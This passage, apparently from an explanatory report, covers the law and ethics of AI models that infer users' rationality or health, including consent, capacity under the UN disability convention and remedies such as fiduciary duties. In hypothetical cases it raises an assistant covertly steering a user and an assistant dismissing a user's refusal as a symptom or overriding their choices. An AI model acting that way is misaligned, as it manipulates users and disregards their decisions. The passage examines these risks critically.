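Some states go further. California's privacy law counts inferences about people's psychological trends, predispositions and aptitudes as personal information. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that companies infer from other data, and lets people sue. The table applies these rules to five cases.

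| Case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| An app infers that a user's memory is failing | Health data, so it needs explicit consent or another exception | Protected as health data in Washington, but usually outside HIPAA |
| An app infers that a user is impulsive | Personal data, but perhaps not health data | Personal information in California, with little protection in many other states |
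| A firm sells the estimate to a lender | It needs a legal basis, and the score may count as an automated decision | Probably a credit report that the person can see and dispute |
| A shop charges a forgetful customer more | It must disclose that the price is personalised, and the AI Act applies only if the harm is significant | Often lawful, though New York requires a notice |
| A chatbot secretly steers a smoker towards quitting | Probably outside the AI Act's bans, but data protection law applies | The FTC might consider it deceptive |

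### Can someone consent to the estimate?

Much of this law relies on consent, which may seem impossible here:

1. Consent is valid only if the person understands what they are agreeing to and is capable of deciding.
2. An assistant estimates someone's rationality because it suspects that their decisions are unreliable.
3. Agreeing to the estimate is one of those decisions.
4. So either the decisions are unreliable and the consent is doubtful, or they are reliable and the estimate isn't needed.

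The second premise is too strong. An assistant needs some model of how people choose before it can learn from anyone's choices, and it is estimating a person's rationality whether it finds that they err 5% of the time or 45%. People who decide well may also want help with particular lapses.

Capacity depends on the decision, but the third premise treats all of a person's decisions alike. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person may be able to make one decision but not another. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision alone doesn't show that they lack it. Giving in to doughnuts every afternoon wouldn't stop Sam from deciding at home one evening whether an assistant may record it.

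The bias an assistant is meant to measure can also affect the decision to consent. Suppose an app offers Sam a free lunch, worth 4 today, in return for data, and sharing the data will lead to a loss of 6 two days later. If Sam discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by 1 plus the delay in days, the lunch is worth 4 and the loss 6/3 = 2, so Sam agrees. If the same exchange were 30 days away, the lunch would be worth 4/31 = 0.13 and the loss 6/33 = 0.18, so Sam would refuse. A company that asks for consent at the moment of the reward is therefore more likely to get it from the people whose impulsivity it wants to measure, and asking well in advance removes that advantage.

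Even people with perfect self-control can have trouble understanding what they are consenting to. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study agreed to let the system record their screens, but they couldn't have known what it would infer, since some of the inferences were new to them. A company could ask for consent twice, first for a short trial and then, after showing people what it had inferred, to keep and use the results. The second consent would be much better informed, but the company would already have made the inferences by then. People would still have to agree to the trial before anyone could tell them what those inferences would be.

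The argument therefore gives good reason to distrust a single click that permits any inference and any use, but it doesn't show that consent is impossible.

### Supporting a decision or replacing it

People who find a decision hard can often make it with help, such as a plainer explanation, more time or a trusted friend. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires countries to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they need to exercise it.

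The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets it as ruling out capacity tests as a reason for denying people the right to decide. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee objects that such tests discriminate against disabled people and presume to "accurately assess the inner-workings of the human mind". It says that if support doesn't reveal what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on their best interests.

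Critics think this goes too far. Freeman and colleagues (2015) argue in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* that it could deprive people of treatment and protection when severe illness leaves them unable to decide. Some countries that ratified the convention still allow substitute decisions, and Canada entered a reservation to keep that option. Capacity under the Mental Capacity Act still depends on whether someone can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information, which is the kind of test the committee objects to.

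The committee's objection applies more strongly to a rationality estimate than to a clinician's assessment, because a clinician can talk to the person about the decision at hand, while an assistant would be extrapolating from lunch choices or mouse clicks. Both the committee's view and the Act imply that a low β shouldn't by itself take away anyone's right to refuse. But the committee's proposal to find the best interpretation of someone's will and preferences also requires assumptions about which of their choices were mistakes.

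An assistant could provide some of the support itself, for instance by explaining a privacy notice, but a relative or an independent adviser would be a better choice. Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and an assistant has an obvious conflict when it explains why its own maker should have the data.

People can also consent in advance. Someone in the early stages of dementia might agree to let an assistant track their memory as it declines. Relying on that consent respects a decision they made while they understood it, but they may object later. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. If the assistant treated the objection as a symptom, it would be using its estimate of the person to dismiss their refusal to be assessed. Advance consent is therefore a good reason to start tracking,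 but a poor reason to continue over the person's protests unless stopping would put them in serious danger.

### Remedies and what they cost

The estimate could stay on Sam's phone, so that the shop receives only the order. The shop's marketing department then wouldn't see the estimate, but the shop could still make its own from enough orders. Keeping the estimate on the phone also makes it harder for outside researchers to check whether the system misjudges certain groups, and it doesn't protect Sam from a controlling partner who can unlock the phone.

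A right to see and contest the estimate would help with some errors. The woman observed during spring break could have pointed out that the week was unusual. But if someone objects to a rationality estimate of β = 0.5, neither side can easily prove the right value, because a different β combined with different preferences may fit the same choices. Letting people correct the facts behind the estimate and challenge its consequences is more practical than arguing about the number. Seeing an estimate can also hurt someone, as it briefly hurt the man who wondered whether he cooked too much.

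Europeans have a right of access to their data, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights as workers. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposed GDPR amendments would weaken employees' data protection rights. Member states also want to make it simpler for organisations to deal with requests they consider unfounded or excessive. Repeated requests from someone checking whether an estimate of their rationality has changed might seem excessive.

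Estimates could also expire. A month of bad choices after a bereavement shouldn't affect the estimate of someone's rationality for years, and Article 12 similarly requires that measures affecting legal capacity last as short a time as possible. But expiry makes slow changes harder to notice. If an assistant deletes everything after three months, it can't compare this year's missed payments with those of five years ago.

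Purpose limits would let an assistant use the estimate to interpret Sam's orders but not to set prices. The GDPR already requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Such limits are hard to police when one company runs both the assistant and the shop. Strict limits can also block helpful uses, such as a bank's warning that a customer seems to be falling for a scam.

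Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a remedy that depends less on consent. A *fiduciary*, such as a lawyer or trustee, must act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. The law imposes these duties because the client is vulnerable and can't specify in a contract everything the fiduciary should do. Both reasons also apply to someone who can't foresee what an assistant will infer about them. A duty of loyalty would forbid the streaming service's tactic without anyone having to prove significant harm.

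Benthall and Shekman say designers should first decide whom the system serves and in what context, then assess those people's best interests, and only then build it to be loyal and careful. The EU's Data Governance Act already places similar duties on services that manage people's data for them. In the United States, bills from 2021 and 2022 would have extended such duties to more companies, but Congress didn't pass them.

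A loyal assistant still needs a view of what is good for Sam. Trustees can follow the prudent investor rule, which relies on established financial theory, but there is no comparable standard for choosing lunch. A loyal assistant that misread Sam could override Sam's choices while trying to act in Sam's interest. It may also have to charge its users, because it can't earn commission from doughnut sellers.

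Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, held focus groups with experts and 26 potential users about assistants that would make privacy decisions for people. Participants generally wanted the assistant to rely mainly on users' stated preferences. They disagreed about whether it should also infer preferences from behaviour, which some found intrusive. The potential users wanted explanations, the ability to override decisions, and a kill switch for deleting their data quickly. They came from a Dutch law faculty, so other people may care more or less about these things.

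An assistant can often help without estimating anyone's rationality. Suppose 10 of every 100 streaming customers are forgetful, and a reminder makes them as likely to cancel as everyone else. Each forgetful customer gains 23.3 from the reminder, for a total of 233 per 100 customers. If each reminder also causes annoyance equivalent to a loss of 1, reminding only the forgetful customers produces a net gain of 223, and reminding everyone produces 133. Reminding everyone instead of measuring their memory therefore lowers the average net gain by 0.9 per customer, which many would probably accept.

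The same approach can work for β. An assistant could record that hurried choices are unreliable, rather than that Leo is, and treat Leo's and Nora's hurried choices alike. This would lose some accuracy if Leo chose worse than Nora under the same pressure. Deliberately making things go wrong to test people would recover some of that accuracy, but it is far more intrusive than asking them again when they have more time. Burdensome help, such as a ten-minute delay on every order, is harder to justify imposing on everyone, so the assistant could offer it as an option.
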